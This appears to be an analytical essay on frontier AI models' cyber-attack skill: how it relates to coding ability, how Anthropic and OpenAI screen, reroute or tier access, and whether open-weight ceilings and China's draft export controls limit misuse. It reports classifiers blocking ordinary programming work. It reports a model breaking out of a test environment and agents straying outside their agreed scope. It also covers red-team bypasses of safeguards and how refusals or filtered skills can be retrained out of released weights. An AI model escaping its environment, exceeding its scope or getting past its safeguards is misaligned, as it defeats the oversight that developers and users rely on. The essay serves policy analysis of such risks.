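The UK's AI Security Institute sees models' growing skill at cyberattacks as a by-product of better autonomy, reasoning and programming, according to The Decoder's article on GPT-5.5. If so, a model that is excellent at programming but poor at attacks should be hard to find.

The spring models fit this view. According to the blogger harshitrathod (2026), Opus 4.6 scored 53.4% on SWE-bench Pro, which tests whether a model can repair real software, and Mythos Preview scored 77.8%. The coding score rose by less than half, while the number of complete Firefox exploits rose from 2 to 181. Counting only complete exploits exaggerates the change in cyber skill, as it did between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

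Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* shows a similar jump at OpenAI in late 2025, from 27% on hacking exercises with GPT-5 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model built for programming. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coding, because OpenAI may have changed other parts of the training too.

Opus 5 is a better test because Anthropic left cyber tasks out of its training and still produced an excellent programming model. The Frontier-Bench comparison with Claude Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 behind classifiers, may overstate Opus 5's lead. When a classifier blocked either model, Opus 4.8 answered instead, and Anthropic expected this to happen far more often with Fable 5. Fable 5's score may therefore be lower partly because Opus 4.8 answered some of the tasks.

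Anthropic also ran programming tasks on Mythos 5 itself, as part of its tests of whether models can do AI research. The next table compares two of those tasks with two exploit tests. One task is to build a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run, and the other is to make a piece of low-level code run faster. The ExploitBench score for Opus 4.7 comes from Anthropic's Opus 4.8 card, which reports tests with three trials per flaw instead of five.

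| Measure | Opus 4.7 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler task, complex tests passed | 70.4% | 80.9% | 85.3% |
| Low-level code task, best speed-up | 372 times | 449 times | 431 times |
| ExploitBench, average flags with encouragement to continue | 3.66 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
| Firefox, complete exploits | 1.2% | 52.4% | 88.4% |

Opus 5 passed 95% as many compiler tests as Mythos 5 and captured 94% as many ExploitBench flags. On these averages, it trailed Mythos 5 by about as much in cyber skill as in programming, even without cyber training. The two models differed greatly only in complete Firefox exploits. Three models are too few for a meaningful correlation, and all three come from one company, but the table gives little evidence that Anthropic separated coding from cyber skill in general.

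The spring results show more clearly which part of cyber skill can be separated out. Anthropic tested four models on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model gets a rough description of a known flaw and must reproduce it. The table shows the results beside the same models' Firefox scores.

| Model | CyberGym, flaws reproduced | Firefox, at least partial control | Firefox, complete exploits |
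|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 65.2% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 73.1% | 35.2% | 1.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.8% | 68.8% | 8.8% |
| Mythos Preview | 83.1% | 86.8% | 70.8% |

Opus 4.8 reproduced 95% as many flaws as Mythos Preview but completed only about an eighth as many exploits. Even Sonnet 4.6, which completed no exploits, reproduced more than three quarters as many flaws as Mythos Preview. The models rank in the same order in every column, and the differences grow as the task gets closer to a working attack.

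Reproducing a described flaw is easier than finding an unknown one, and Anthropic later retired CyberGym because the best models were scoring near its maximum. OSS-Fuzz, which gives no hints, showed a much larger gap in discovery that spring. Opus 4.8 found something on 38.5% of the targets and Mythos Preview on 76.7%. Opus 5, still without cyber training, reached 79.4% eight weeks after Opus 4.8. So vulnerability discovery can lag too, but it seems to come with general improvements, while complete exploits take longer.

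Exploit development is therefore easier to separate from coding than vulnerability discovery is. To some extent, a developer can train a model to find bugs for its owners but not to build attacks. It is hard to say to what extent, because the measure that shows the widest separation is also the most likely to jump when a model improves slightly.

### An untrained skill still grows

A capability ceiling is a limit that a developer deliberately keeps on the offensive cyber skill of a model it releases, or on the part of that skill users can reach. To keep one through training, a developer would have to choose a maximum score, test the model during training, and change the training whenever the model exceeds that score. Anthropic doesn't claim to have done this with Opus 5. It reports that the model improved substantially at cyber tasks because it became more generally capable.

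The improvement brought Opus 5 close to Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had refused to sell. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 flags with encouragement to continue and 9.55 without. Opus 5, released to the public fifteen weeks after Mythos Preview was announced, averaged 10.14 and 9.62. The models had different numbers of trials, so such small differences mean little, but Opus 5 was clearly no longer behind on this measure.

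Opus 5 still produced fewer complete exploits than Mythos Preview. On Firefox it completed 131 in 250 trials, compared with 177 for Mythos Preview, and on OSS-Fuzz it completed 4, compared with 12. Anthropic's claim that Opus 5 trailed its best model in July was true, but the phrase "intentionally avoided training" could mislead readers into thinking that Opus 5 was a weak attacker.

The change from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 is harder to interpret. In six weeks, the share of Firefox trials with at least partial control nearly doubled, from 35.2% to 68.8%. Anthropic had tried to reduce the skill in Opus 4.7 but only avoided teaching it to Opus 4.8, so the jump could be the skill recovering after Anthropic stopped suppressing it. It could equally be ordinary progress. On OSS-Fuzz, the two models were about equal, and Opus 4.7 got further on its best targets, which is evidence against recovery as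 the full explanation.

If leaving out cyber tasks does delay the skill, the length of the delay depends on how quickly the developer's models are improving. For Anthropic in 2026, the delay seems to have been a few months at most. A company that wanted to keep the skill down permanently would have to actively reduce it in each new model, probably by more each time.

### Why Anthropic held back

Anthropic had promised to keep Mythos Preview restricted and to test new safeguards on less capable models first, and it wrote that Opus 4.7 was the first such model. It hoped that lessons from real use would help it work towards "a broad release of Mythos-class models". This stated reason explains why Anthropic wanted a weaker model to experiment on, but it doesn't fully explain why the company tried to weaken Opus 4.7 further, since that model may already have been far enough behind Mythos Preview.

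Anthropic gave no reason for leaving cyber tasks out of Opus 5's training. It listed some benefits of a less dangerous model, including less restrictive classifiers, but did not say it had designed the training to get them.

Neither announcement mentions avoiding government action as a reason, so the idea that Anthropic had this in mind is an inference. It is a tempting one because Anthropic launched Opus 5 less than four weeks after the government lifted its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and a second forced withdrawal would have been very damaging. The company also stressed that Opus 5 "does not advance the frontier in risky, dual-use capabilities", wording that closely resembles its 30 June promise to give officials early access to models that materially advance the frontier.

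The earlier models weaken this argument. Anthropic had already tried to reduce cyber skill in April, and it left cyber tasks out of the training of Opus 4.8, which it released on 28 May. The executive order came five days after that release, and the suspension two weeks after it. Anthropic can't have been reacting to either when it trained Opus 4.8, though it may have expected some kind of regulation. It continued the practice with Opus 5. That model's training data ran only to May, so Anthropic had probably done much of the planning before the suspension, although it could still have changed the later stages.

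The language about the frontier also predates the promise. Anthropic used almost the same phrase in the Opus 4.8 card, drawing on its Responsible Scaling Policy. That policy requires a new public risk analysis for any model significantly more capable than those Anthropic has already analysed. Anthropic also says it may skip some expensive studies for models that don't push the frontier. The policy no longer has a cyber category, so these rules don't explain the missing cyber tasks, but they do explain why Anthropic would describe Opus 5 in those words without a regulator in mind.

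On the day it released Opus 4.8, Anthropic also announced that it would soon offer models with Mythos-level cyber skill to all customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). Evidently the company was willing to sell strong cyber skill to the public once it had good enough safeguards. It did so two weeks later with Fable 5.

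Several commercial reasons could explain Opus 5's limited cyber skill just as well. A model that is less able to attack needs fewer blocks, and programmers dislike blocks. Anthropic let Opus 5 search source code for flaws, which it had not let Fable 5 do, to help "coding customers develop more secure code". Customers could also use Opus 5 without agreeing to let Anthropic retain their data. The company may simply have wanted to focus its training on ordinary programming and office work, where most of its customers are.

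Bathgate suspected in April that Anthropic was saving its best cyber performance for Mythos, and predicted that the Opus family might split into models that each specialise in some tasks and fall behind in others. Keeping a separate, more tightly controlled model for security work would be ordinary product planning, but it would also lower the risk of misuse, so the commercial and safety motives are hard to tell apart.

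OpenAI planned a different response to the same dual-use problem. In December 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine, it intended to train its models to refuse harmful requests while staying useful for education and defence, and to add access controls, monitoring and outside testing. Training a model to refuse changes what it will do for most users but doesn't remove the skill. OpenAI said it wanted to help security teams that are short of people and money, and a deliberately weakened model would help them less.

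Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, after the White House had shown companies its framework, and the model matched or exceeded the best Mythos model on Anthropic's cyber tests. This is evidence against the view that Anthropic mainly wanted to avoid government attention, because a company determined to keep its Opus models below the government's threshold probably wouldn't have released such a capable one. Anthropic may have decided by then that its safeguards and its relations with officials were good enough, or it may never have been trying to stay below the threshold.

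## Limiting cyber use after release, and what it costs programmers

Anthropic offered one model as two products, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for approved defenders, which let it leave the model's skills intact. Programmers using Fable 5 got the model's full capabilities on any request the classifiers didn't block, but the classifiers sometimes misclassified ordinary programming as an attack.

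### One model, two products

Glasswing members who had been using Claude Mythos Preview could upgrade to Mythos 5, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic’s new model is Mythos on a leash*. Anthropic planned to add more organisations over time, including federal agencies. Fable 5 needed more preparation, so in the month before launch Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards.

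Under a new condition for both products, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, even when a customer reaches the model through another company's service. It told CyberScoop that the policy was specific to its safeguards work. Classifiers have to decide within moments, but Anthropic can search the stored traffic later for patterns of misuse.

Anthropic also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. If a request gets past one of these defences, another may still stop it, but most of what an ordinary customer notices comes from the classifiers.

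### What happens to a request

The owner of the photo-sharing program might ask Fable 5 why long captions crash it. Anthropic explained the screening in the system card for Claude Opus 5, which uses the same cyber classifier as Fable 5, with one exception.

A probe first screens all traffic for patterns associated with harmful cyber use. It checks the model's internal activity, meaning the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Exchanges that the probe flags go to a classifier, a separate language model that checks the conversation more carefully. The system combines the two results to decide whether to block the exchange.

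Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of harmful exchanges and then on attacks that automated testers generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks that a model carries out by itself, because those could enable misuse on a large scale. The classifier therefore has to be most sensitive during the kind of work that programmers most want to hand over to strong coding models.

If the system blocks the owner's question in one of Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead and she sees a notice about the switch. Customers who connect their own software to the model have been able to turn on the same automatic fallback since July. Without it, they get no answer to a blocked question.

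Users lose much less from a fallback than from a refusal. Anthropic described Opus 4.8 as highly capable in its own right, in a launch post quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, and the model could probably find a missing length check. A fallback helps people doing security work less, because Opus 4.8 has safeguards too. CyberScoop reported that these safeguards cut the share of known flaws the model could reproduce from nearly 80% to about 1%.

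### Four categories of cyber use

Anthropic had sorted requests to Mythos Preview into three groups. After the government suspended Fable 5 and Anthropic restored it in July, the company published a list of four groups. The table gives examples of harmless requests that could fall into each.

| Category | What it includes | A harmless example | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
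| Prohibited use | Malware, ransomware, evading antivirus software, moving stolen data | A security team disguises a dummy virus to check that the company's antivirus software still catches it | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, penetration testing, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot | A tester breaks into a shop's website at the owner's request | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
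| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can find, scanning systems that are open to the public | An administrator lists which of her company's servers outsiders can reach | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, reading logs, taking malware apart to study it | A programmer adds the missing length check to the photo program | Allow |

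Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques. It blocks them anyway because they are common in real attacks and help attackers much more than they help defenders.

Whether a high-risk dual-use request is legitimate or harmful depends on who is asking and whether the target's owner has agreed. A classifier can't establish either from the wording, since an attacker can claim to be a hired security tester. More training data won't solve this, so AI developers have to check users' identities separately.

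Anthropic's rule for vulnerability discovery is also hard to apply. Fable 5 is allowed to look for flaws that other widely available models can find, but should not find those that usually only top experts could. Nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until somebody finds it, so a classifier screening a request to check code has to predict whether there is a flaw and how hard it will be to find.

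The rule also changes as other tools improve, so the same request to the same model can go from high risk to low risk. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. If a model had helped an attacker find it before any other tool could, the attacker would have gained a great deal. Today every scanner detects it, so the same help would gain the attacker nothing.

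### The safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. Only requests that look clearly safe get through, so the classifiers are more likely to catch a harmful request that looks only slightly suspicious.

Suppose 2,000 requests touch on security and five of them are harmful. A classifier with a narrow margin might stop four of the five and also block 40 harmless requests, while one with a wide margin might stop all five but block 300 harmless ones. Whether it is worth blocking 260 more harmless requests to stop the fifth harmful one depends mostly on what the model could have done for the person who sent it.

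For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than for any earlier launch. It expected the false positives to frustrate users but accepted them so it could offer the model's other abilities widely. At launch, it admitted that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal".

The margin also limits the damage from bypasses. If somebody gets slightly past the classifier's boundary, the model will probably just answer one of the harmless requests in the margin. Anthropic classified the Amazon researchers' finding as this kind of bypass. It also thinks that making any model fully resistant to bypasses is probably impossible, so even a wide margin reduces the risk without removing it.

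### The cost to Fable 5's users

Fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to early data from Anthropic. Tech Jack Solutions, which relayed the figure, cautioned that nobody had verified it independently. The safeguards also rerouted requests about biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on a model's answers), longform.social reports, and the share of fallbacks caused by cyber requests alone is unknown.

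An average also hides large differences between users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5, because it refused some of their test prompts or handed them to Opus 4.8. The fallback rate varied by test and reached 100% on ProgramBench, a programming test. A programmer whose work resembles that test could see a fallback every day, while someone who drafts letters with Fable 5 may never see one. Some evaluators also withheld their private questions because of the 30-day retention rule, which made it even harder for buyers to learn what they were buying.

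Users reported that the filters caught harmless requests. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes one user whose entire input was "hello!" and another who wanted help editing a résumé for an application security job. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a downgrade after the question "What is protein?", which presumably set off the biology safeguards. Developers also complained about blocks on standard server programming and system configuration, according to Tech Jack Solutions. These reports show that the filters caught routine work, including work close to security, but they can't show how often.

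Other users hardly noticed the filters. The review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* mentions only one block, on questions about the model's own system card. It favors reducing the fallback rate to 1% and then 0.1%, but argues that the practical alternative to Fable 5's filters was to use Opus all the time. That was a fair description in June, but by late July customers could also choose Opus 5, which was close to Fable 5 in general ability and had fewer blocks.

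Fable 5's false positives became more frequent before that. The classifier Anthropic added in June blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, but Anthropic acknowledged that it would also flag harmless requests more often "during routine coding and debugging tasks". Anthropic classes debugging as benign, so these extra blocks are false positives by its definition.

Anthropic did not say how large the increase was. The figure of under 5% dates from the June launch, so the rate for programmers was probably higher after Fable 5 returned.

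A developer can also reduce false positives by improving the classifier without changing the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* reports that an updated biology classifier triggers on many fewer harmless requests than the version used at launch.

### Opus 5 and the line between source code and compiled programs

Claude Opus 5 came with one major change to the cyber rules. The model may look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled programs (binaries), which contain the machine instructions that a computer runs.

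The owner of the photo-sharing program has its source code, so she can ask Opus 5 to search it for flaws. An outsider attacking a commercial program usually has only the compiled version, or binary. Anthropic therefore treats searching source code as mostly defensive and searching a binary as more often offensive, though it accepts that some people have innocent reasons to examine a binary. For example, the owner might have bought an image-processing component sold only in compiled form, and Opus 5 would refuse to check it.

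The rule separates defenders from attackers less well for open-source software, because attackers can read that source code too. Anthropic relies on security researchers' long-held view that finding flaws helps defenders more than attackers. Opus 5 still blocks exploit generation and penetration testing, so an attacker who finds a flaw with it must build the attack some other way.

Malware usually arrives in compiled form, and taking it apart to study it is in the benign category. Even for compiled programs, then, the classifier has to distinguish between users' purposes, such as an analyst studying malware and somebody searching an ordinary program for a vulnerability to exploit.

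In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that, based on its testing, it expected the classifiers "to intervene around 85% less often" than Fable 5's. The company made this forecast before it could count many interruptions in customers' work.

The announcement describes Opus 5's safeguards as similar to Opus 4.8's, with stronger protection on a narrow range of cyber tasks. The system card describes them as matching Fable 5's, with one change. Both descriptions can be true if Opus 5 forbids nearly the same harmful requests as Fable 5 but interrupts legitimate work about as rarely as the earlier Opus models.

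Anthropic's tests support that reading. To measure interruptions, it sampled cyber-related sessions from Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones. Opus 5 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 did, and Anthropic concluded that programmers would find Opus 5 similar to use to earlier Opus models. When tested on harmful requests, Opus 5's classifiers caught nearly as many as Fable 5's did.

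If both results are correct, most of Fable 5's cyber blocks stopped work that Anthropic was willing to allow three weeks after Fable 5 returned. A fixed set of harmful requests is an easy test, though, because a wide margin is meant to stop attackers who reword their requests until one works. Anthropic tested that separately with an automated attacker that could make 400 calls per session, and Opus 5's safeguards held up about as well as Fable 5's.

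Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, spent roughly 100 hours trying to bypass the safeguards and completed one of the test tasks, using prompting that Anthropic didn't expect to work on other tasks. Two other outside testers completed none: 10a Labs, which spent around 16 hours, and Gray Swan, which used an automated attacker. The results are encouraging, but they don't establish how well the safeguards would work against a criminal with months to spend, because Anthropic hired the testers and chose the tasks.

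### From 500 interruptions to 75

If programmers ran 10,000 sessions with Fable 5 and 5% of them fell back, 500 sessions would be interrupted. If Opus 5 cut that number by 85%, 75 would be interrupted, or less than 1%.

The calculation gives a rough sense of scale but combines two figures that measure different things. The 5% is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a fallback for any reason, including biology and distillation. The 85% concerns how often the cyber classifiers intervene, and one long session can contain several interventions.

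If only 300 of the 500 sessions involved cybersecurity, an 85% cut would reduce those to 45 and would not apply to the other 200. Anthropic also published the 5% figure before it added the stricter classifier in June and the 85% figure afterwards, so Opus 5 may look better partly because Fable 5 had become worse.

How much a user benefits also depends on their work. Someone who searches source code for flaws all day might go from constant blocks to almost none, because Opus 5 allows that task outright. A penetration tester would see little improvement.

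Through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, approved users can have blocks removed for vulnerability research and for bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders who report flaws. Enterprise customers can also apply for permission for penetration testing. Members who joined before July got a less restricted version of Opus 5 on launch day.

### OpenAI's way of sorting users

OpenAI began rerouting cyber requests when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February, four months before Fable 5 appeared. Automated monitors sent suspicious traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* said the company expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic, but gave no percentage. It acknowledged that the monitors might occasionally flag work unrelated to security.

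OpenAI made most of these early checks on whole accounts, so a programmer flagged by mistake could lose access to GPT-5.3-Codex until they joined the company's trusted-access programme. This could do more damage than a false positive later did with Fable 5, which reroutes individual requests. OpenAI planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced the programme on the day GPT-5.3-Codex came out. Individuals could verify their identity on a website, and companies could apply for access for whole teams. OpenAI hoped very few users would need to join.

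In April OpenAI added higher levels of verification that unlocked stronger tools. The highest level gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a less restricted model. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's much narrower release of Mythos Preview. OpenAI was trying to reach many more defenders, so it had to rely more on checking people it didn't know.

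Even approved users couldn't get help with stealing passwords, deploying malware or attacking other people's systems without permission under the version of Trusted Access for Cyber that OpenAI announced in May, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*.

In August OpenAI reorganised access under the name Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, without the outer layer of screening, for jobs like finding flaws and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained specifically for security work, including exploit development.

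To compare the tiers, OpenAI measured how often models complete advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting past a login check. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

Removing the screening made almost no difference on these requests because GPT-5.6 Sol itself had learned to refuse them. OpenAI had to train another version to reduce the refusals. OpenAI says its normal screening can block everyday defence work, but the test doesn't show how much Daybreak Blue helps with that because it covers only the most sensitive work.

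GPT-5.6-Cyber's main advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol seems to be that it refuses fewer requests. For many tasks, it gives approved defenders about the same level of skill. It beat Sol at exploiting known flaws on ExploitGym but did worse on ExploitBench under the standard limit of 300 turns. It also did worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributed to its shorter, less detailed reports.

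The public version of GPT-6 Astra also refuses such requests, even from some approved users. Astra refused every task on RemoteExploitBench, a test of attacks over a network, even under Daybreak Blue, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November to selected Daybreak Red customers, completed 95% of the same tasks. It failed one task because, according to OpenAI, it couldn't get an exploit to work remotely. OpenAI rates the model Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

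Unlike its predecessor, GPT-6 Cyber also seems clearly more skilled than the general model. OpenAI says it outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. OpenAI reported that the model found 81 new high-severity flaws in Firefox and built working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 with the same testing system. TechCrunch reported that the Linux work cost $1.2 million.

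Those results show how much defenders lose without access to such a model. They also show why OpenAI didn't offer it to everyone, since a criminal with the same access could have kept the exploits instead of reporting them.

Trusted access has its own drawbacks. Daybreak users agree to monitoring and sign legal statements about how they will use the model, and since September individual users have needed hardware security keys, small devices that make an account harder to steal. A security company can meet these requirements more easily than a programmer who needs an answer to one blocked question. Some security researchers also told TechCrunch that Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who don't face them.

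Vetting the user doesn't prevent the model itself from doing harm, such as attacking a system outside the agreed scope. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits researchers set. ETV Bharat reports that the model avoided out-of-scope services in 99.93% of tests without special instructions, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. At those rates, 10,000 tests would produce about seven violations instead of about 550.

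### Why a less skilled model can have looser blocks

If Fable 5's classifiers miss a harmful request, the model can answer it with Mythos 5's full skill, which could help an attacker much more than an answer from Opus 4.8 to the same request.

In the example with 2,000 requests, a wide margin stopped one more harmful request but caused 260 extra interruptions. That may be worthwhile if the model behind the classifier can build browser exploits that nobody else's model can, but the interruptions prevent almost no harm if the attacker could get the same help from several models already on sale.

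Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 because, according to its system card, the model was significantly less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5. So if a developer leaves cyber tasks out of training and the model is less capable of cyberattacks as a result, its safeguards can interrupt programmers less often.

It is harder to say how much of the 85% came from Opus 5's lower skill, because Anthropic unblocked discovery, where the model nearly matches Mythos 5, and kept blocking exploitation, where it is weaker. Anthropic could accept the risk of more discovery partly because an attacker who got past the block on exploitation would still have a model that is worse than Mythos 5 at building exploits.

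Claude Fable 5.1, the next Fable model, partly separates the two causes. Without its safeguards, it has more cyber skill than Opus 5 or Fable 5, yet it also lets every customer look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic therefore didn't need a weaker model to allow this, although Opus 5's users got permission more than five weeks earlier. Because of Fable 5.1's greater skill, Anthropic gave it a wider safety margin, so programmers who chose it had more requests blocked that were probably harmless. Anthropic said it was still working to improve the classifiers.

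## Open-weight models and whether a ceiling limits misuse

Anthropic can tighten the classifiers on Claude Fable 5.1 at any time because every request passes through them before a customer gets an answer. The developer of an open-weight model loses that option when it publishes the weights. Any lasting limit on the model's cyber skill then has to be in the weights, and anyone who downloads them can try to train the limit away.

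In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on AI attack technology, and over the next few weeks Moonshot AI and Tencent released models with reduced offensive skill. Those reductions prevent attacks only if attackers would have used the missing skill and can't get it from another model.

### Why the limit has to be in the weights

A classifier that screens requests runs separately from the model, so it doesn't come with the weights. If a developer offers an open coding model on its own website and screens requests there, somebody who asks for ransomware gets a refusal. The same person can then download the weights, run the model on rented computers and ask again without any screening. The developer doesn't see this second request, so it can't keep records, close an account or fix a bypass. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of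 Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights.

A model's trained tendency to refuse is part of its released weights, but users can remove it by training the model further on examples of compliance. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls the guardrails on open-weight models ineffective and easy to remove.

The developer can also filter the skill out of the training data or suppress it after training. Suppression has worked poorly in experiments, where training on ten unrelated examples restored most of what unlearning had hidden. Filtering has worked better. In the biology experiment by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, the filtered models resisted relearning the removed knowledge when trained on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out.

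That is less protection than it sounds, because a criminal group could match the tested amount of training for very little money. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token, so training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes about 12 billion billion calculations, which one high-end AI chip can do in about nine hours. The researchers tested no further, so a full recovery may cost more, and a model with a trillion parameters needs many chips working together.

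Cyber skill may also be easier to restore than knowledge of biological weapons. Exploits and patches are public, and a computer can check whether an exploit worked, as ExploitBench does with its flags. Someone with the weights could therefore use reinforcement learning to reward the model for successful attacks, building on the programming skill that the developer left in place.

Most users won't do any of this. But a ceiling on an open model has to withstand the most capable person who wants to remove it, because that person can upload the retrained copy for everyone else.

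### China's draft export controls

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of the country's list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The draft, which Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026) reproduces in Chinese, proposes 40 additions, 23 of them in AI. The ministries invited comments until 15 November. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies also have to register any export of the listed technologies until the final list takes effect, which no earlier revision required.

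Two of the AI entries concern cyberattacks. According to the commerce ministry, as reported in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), the draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code or to mutate it, for instance so that antivirus software no longer recognises it. Exports of technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery would need a licence. The ministry warned that the banned technology could help non-state groups attack critical infrastructure, defence companies and government systems.

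The draft therefore treats finding flaws more leniently than writing attack code, much as Anthropic's rules for Claude Opus 5 do. Its implications for a general coding model, which can do both, are less clear. Exporters must judge for themselves whether their technology requires registration, according to the ministry's answers in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

The controls are lenient towards open-source releases. They exclude technology that is already public, and companies that publish AI technology in future would get automatic licences almost as soon as they file. These licences presumably help only with restricted technology, because banned technology can't be licensed. If so, a developer that wants to publish its weights has a reason to make sure officials can't class the model as malicious-code technology, and one way to do that is to reduce the model's offensive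 skill.

The ministry also said that offering foreigners a restricted model through an app, a website or an API (a connection from the customer's own software) does not count as exporting it. A foreign attacker might still use a skilled Chinese model this way, but only on servers where the developer can screen requests. The draft is therefore strictest about releases that the developer can no longer control, whereas the US review framework exempts open-weight models.

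Another entry covers the most advanced models whatever their cyber skill. On ChinaTalk's reading, a developer would need a licence to export the weights of a model that passes any of these thresholds:

- training that used at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations;
- at least two trillion parameters;
- a place in the world's top ten on public rankings.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the entry more narrowly, as applying to models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, and that the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four models had passed the second threshold. The rankings could include safety, so removing a model's attack skills might bring it under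 the controls by making it one of the world's safest.

The ministry called the revision routine and said it targeted no country. Charles Li of TeamT5, which tracks cyber activity in Asia, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees these capabilities as strategic assets. That view fits a rule that restricts exports but not use inside China, though Beijing could also fear misuse.

### Whether the draft caused the reductions

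Ding and Anderson describe the Chinese companies' changes as following the government's proposal. The table sets out the order of events.

| Developer and model | What the developer did | Timing relative to the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | Carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws before publishing the weights | About seven weeks before |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Removed cyber-related data from training | Announced eight days after |
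| Tencent, Hy4 | Reduced cyber functions before release | Released in November, at least two weeks after |
| Alibaba, newest flagship Qwen | Kept the full model's weights private | Reported a month after |

Eight days is too short to choose new training data, train a very large model on it and test the result, so Moonshot must have decided on the change before the draft appeared. But the ministry says it had already consulted the main companies in the affected industries. It doesn't name them, so it's unclear whether Moonshot knew what was coming.

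The company's stated reason was that it did not want open weights to raise the limit of cyber capability. It may also have wanted to make up for an embarrassing incident in which its earlier model, Kimi K3, broke out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute. Kimi K3 did not go on to attack other companies, but researchers said the incident showed a lack of cybersecurity controls.

Tencent had more time to react, and a company can suppress some behaviour late in training. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models' cyber abilities would reach a threshold where they could do real harm. That suggests Tencent was worried about both the danger and the regulator, though he was speaking about models in general.

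The draft is a weaker explanation for Alibaba's decision. It would grant automatic licences for open releases and exempt models that are already public, so ChinaTalk sees an incentive to publish large models before the rule becomes final. Alibaba instead kept the model's weights private. Its earlier Qwen3.8-Max was above the two-trillion-parameter threshold and the company plans models several times larger, so it may have preferred to avoid the licensing question. It may also have wanted customers to pay for access. Keeping the weights private lets Alibaba use classifiers, though it doesn't reduce the model's cyber skill.

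The draft could have influenced any of these decisions, but we can't tell from the dates whether it caused any of them. In early November, China's economic planning agency also said it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers, so the companies had several government signals to respond to.

Ding and Anderson report the reductions in Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro but give no test scores from the companies or anyone else. A convincing test would compare Kimi K3.1 Pro with Kimi K3 on exploit development and ordinary programming, then repeat the cyber tests after an outsider had trained the model further. Without that last step, even a very low score would apply only to the model as Moonshot published it, which an attacker can modify.

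The one model in the table with published outside results is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai did not claim to have weakened.

### What attackers can already download

Suppose criminals make 3,000 attempts a month with the best open model available, and 4% succeed. A new open model would raise the success rate to 6%, adding 60 successful attacks a month. Leaving out the extra skill to stay under the ceiling would prevent 180 successful attacks if a rival published a model with that skill three months later, and none if such a model were already available.

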